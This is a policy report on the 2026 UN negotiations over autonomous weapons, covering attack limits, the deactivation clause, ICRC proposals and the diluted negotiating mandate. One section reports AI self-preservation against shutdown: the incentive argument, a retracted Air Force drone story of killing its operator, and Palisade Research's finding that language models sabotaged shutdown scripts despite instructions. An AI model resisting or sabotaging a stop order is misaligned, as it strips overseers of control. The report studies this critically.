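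The limit on the number of attacks was the most disputed. In den Bosch removed it in August 2026 because governments disagreed about whether it was needed in a text that already restricted the scale of an operation. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript, records both sides of the argument as it continued on 1 September. Czechia said that a defensive weapon facing many incoming threats may have to fire many times in a short period. Türkiye said that no one could sensibly fix a number in advance for several platforms working together. Ireland wanted to keep the limit as one of the few concrete restrictions on how long a weapon could go on attacking. Egypt valued the limit because outsiders could check it.

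The limit would have done little to restrict the munitions most likely to be used in large numbers. A loitering munition can attack only once, so it can never exceed a limit of one. An army could release 10,000 of them without breaking the rule, unless the rule counted the whole group as a single weapon. Italy made a related objection that the limit could lead armies to acquire more weapons. A cap on the total number of attacks in an operation would avoid this problem, but nobody appears to have proposed one in that debate.

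### Whether software would obey a stop order

One objection to relying on remote deactivation is that capable software might treat the stop order as an obstacle to its mission. If engineers train a program by giving it 10 points for destroying a target and none for stopping, it will score more on average by blocking the stop order when it can. Giving it 11 points for stopping creates the opposite problem, because the program then scores more by provoking the operator into stopping it. Stuart Russell has made the general argument with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if someone switches it off.

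Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, gave the best-known military example in 2023. He described a simulated drone that killed its operator for calling off its attacks, then destroyed the communications tower that carried the orders. He later said that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had not run such a simulation.

Better evidence comes from software outside weapons. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, found that some language models sabotaged a shutdown script so that they could finish a series of maths problems. Some did this even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

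The objection barely applies to the autonomous weapons now known to be in use. To resist a stop order, software must be able to predict the order's effect and interfere with it. Published descriptions of the Molniya's software mention recognising objects, navigating by camera and steering, but no planning of this kind. The drone also has no receiver, so it cannot receive a stop order. In a weapon with a communications link, a designer can put the abort command in a few lines of ordinary code that the target-recognition software cannot change. Today's weapons are much more likely to fail to stop because of a missing receiver, jamming or damage than because their software resists.

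A simpler program could still ignore a genuine order to stop. Türkiye wants autonomous weapons to be able to complete their missions and defend themselves during electronic interference or a cyberattack. A weapon built to do this might reject a real order as an enemy forgery, especially if jamming had garbled part of it.

The objection will matter more if armies use language models or similar software to direct weapons. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes how the US Department of War pressed the AI company Anthropic early in 2026 to change its terms, which prohibit using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that such models were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the department that reportedly bars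 OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

The most dependable remedy is a separate circuit that cuts off the fuze and that the mission software cannot access. American test ranges already use independent equipment to end the flights of errant missiles. The December draft does not require such a circuit. Its closest provision would prohibit a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, but a weapon could fail to respond to a stop order without changing any parameter.

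### The argument over the clause in September

A draft report that In den Bosch circulated on 7 July 2026 included the clause among the measures for human control. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep all of those measures. Because governments disagreed about whether the measures were obligations, In den Bosch proposed in August to reword the surrounding paragraphs without "should" or "must". Egypt complained that the list no longer identified who had to act, which left states free to treat it as an aspiration.

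India made the most direct objection to the clause on 1 September. Its delegate said timely deactivation depended on the weapon's design and might not always be possible. He wanted looser wording that would also cover redirecting the weapon to another target. India was right that nobody can deactivate a weapon that has no receiver, but the December version had already allowed for this by accepting built-in mechanisms. Redirection would also need a link, and would leave an armed weapon in the air.

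The United States doubted that the clause was always necessary to comply with the rules on attacks. It would have preferred a longer list of measures from which each state could choose. The American delegation objected to making good practice a legal requirement in every case, not to off-switches themselves. The Pentagon's own AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems. In March the delegation had also rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", Varella reported.

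Russia accepted the clause as it stood. This was a small concession, because Russia regarded the measures as examples and maintained that each state should choose its own methods of control. On the looser reading of the clause, even a drone that stops only when its battery runs out would comply.

Italy, Spain and the campaign group Human Rights Watch asked the other delegations to keep the clause. Cuba wanted to go further and have the main paragraph on human control include an effective capacity for people to intervene in, correct or deactivate the weapon.

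Ireland's proposal for the same paragraph could have had more effect on weapons without a communications link. It would have required people to judge whether the weapon's effects would be lawful and to be able to "give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Ireland said this did not mean constant direct control, but it would prevent a single decision before launch from replacing human judgment indefinitely. A drone that no one can contact would have trouble meeting that standard unless its flight was very short. Germany liked most of the proposal but suggested dropping "throughout the operation of the system", which might imply constant oversight. Without those words, setting a timer before launch might be enough to comply.

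### Whether the clause survived

The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the agreed text was not public at first. The surrounding record suggests that the clause remained in the text, perhaps reworded.

On 3 September, In den Bosch introduced a revised draft and went through the main changes. According to the United Nations transcript, he said he had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, but he did not mention removing the deactivation clause. A second UN transcript shows that India still wanted more discussion of the measures that afternoon, so the wording could have changed in the last day and a half. Human Rights Watch later listed the main cuts from the final report, and the clause was not among them. Four days earlier, the organisation had asked governments to keep the clause, so it would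 probably have noticed if the clause had been removed.

The wording may have changed by 1 September. The December draft lists self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation, but Spain's delegate referred to "timely deactivation and neutralization", and India's used similar words. If the later version no longer accepted self-deactivation as an alternative, it would be harder to argue that a drone meets the clause by running out of battery.

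Other cuts weakened the clause even if its words stayed the same. Human Rights Watch reported that the final text no longer refers to design and development. The December draft had required states to consider the measures at those stages, when an off-switch is easiest to add. By the day of a mission, a commander can still shorten it but usually cannot fit a receiver to a thousand drones. The final text also no longer mentions reliability and predictability, which governments could have cited to argue that an off-switch must work reliably.

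The deleted paragraph on manufacturing would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. It allowed them to keep a few for training and developing countermeasures. Participants in a January briefing had objected that this exception came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions without that treaty's reporting duties, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In den Bosch removed the paragraph because some governments thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations.

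Türkiye stated for the record that the report created no new legal obligations, and added that weapons could still navigate and protect themselves without human intervention, as long as they kept to the mission a person had authorised.

### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC considered the July draft good enough to start negotiating a treaty but wanted two additions. The first was a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the Mine Ban Treaty. The ban would cover both the POM-3, the Russian mine that detects footsteps, and a drone programmed to attack anyone it sees.

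The ICRC argued that it was hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a serious risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warned that police forces, armed groups and criminals might use them. The ban would protect a surrendering soldier better than an off-switch that depends on someone watching.

The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Some other objects are lawful targets only while an army is using them. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become civilian during a half-hour flight. The restriction would therefore reduce the need to call off attacks, but it would not protect a cyclist who rides up beside a tank before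 the weapon strikes.

If the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike was searching for propane tanks, the proposed ban on targeting people would not have covered it, but the proposed restriction on targets would have, because a propane tank is not military by nature. Earlier versions of the draft included that restriction, and the December version had a looser one limiting the weapons to military objects, but the July draft had neither.

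### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

A majority of the CCW's parties wanted to turn the draft into a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil had spoken for 39 parties and three observer states (*Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, 2025). By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups. After the September 2026 session the total was 76, including 70 of the 128 parties. But under the consensus rule, any one party could block the start of negotiations by objecting.

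Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria replied that more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. It also complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Britain and China welcomed the report and hoped for a new mandate that everyone could accept.

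The CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. On the morning of 21 November, it rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributed the result to American and Russian opposition.

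An instrument could be a binding protocol to the CCW, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. Changing "should" to "shall" in the deactivation clause would oblige states that joined a protocol to comply, but would not create a legal duty if the clause were in a declaration. Even a binding clause would need a failure rate, a test and a deadline before anyone could say with much confidence that a state had broken it.

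The experts have two years to draw up the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, called the result an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. His criticism may prove too harsh, because governments now have a mandate to write something and a text to start from. But they will still decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol, as either could have blocked negotiations at the start.
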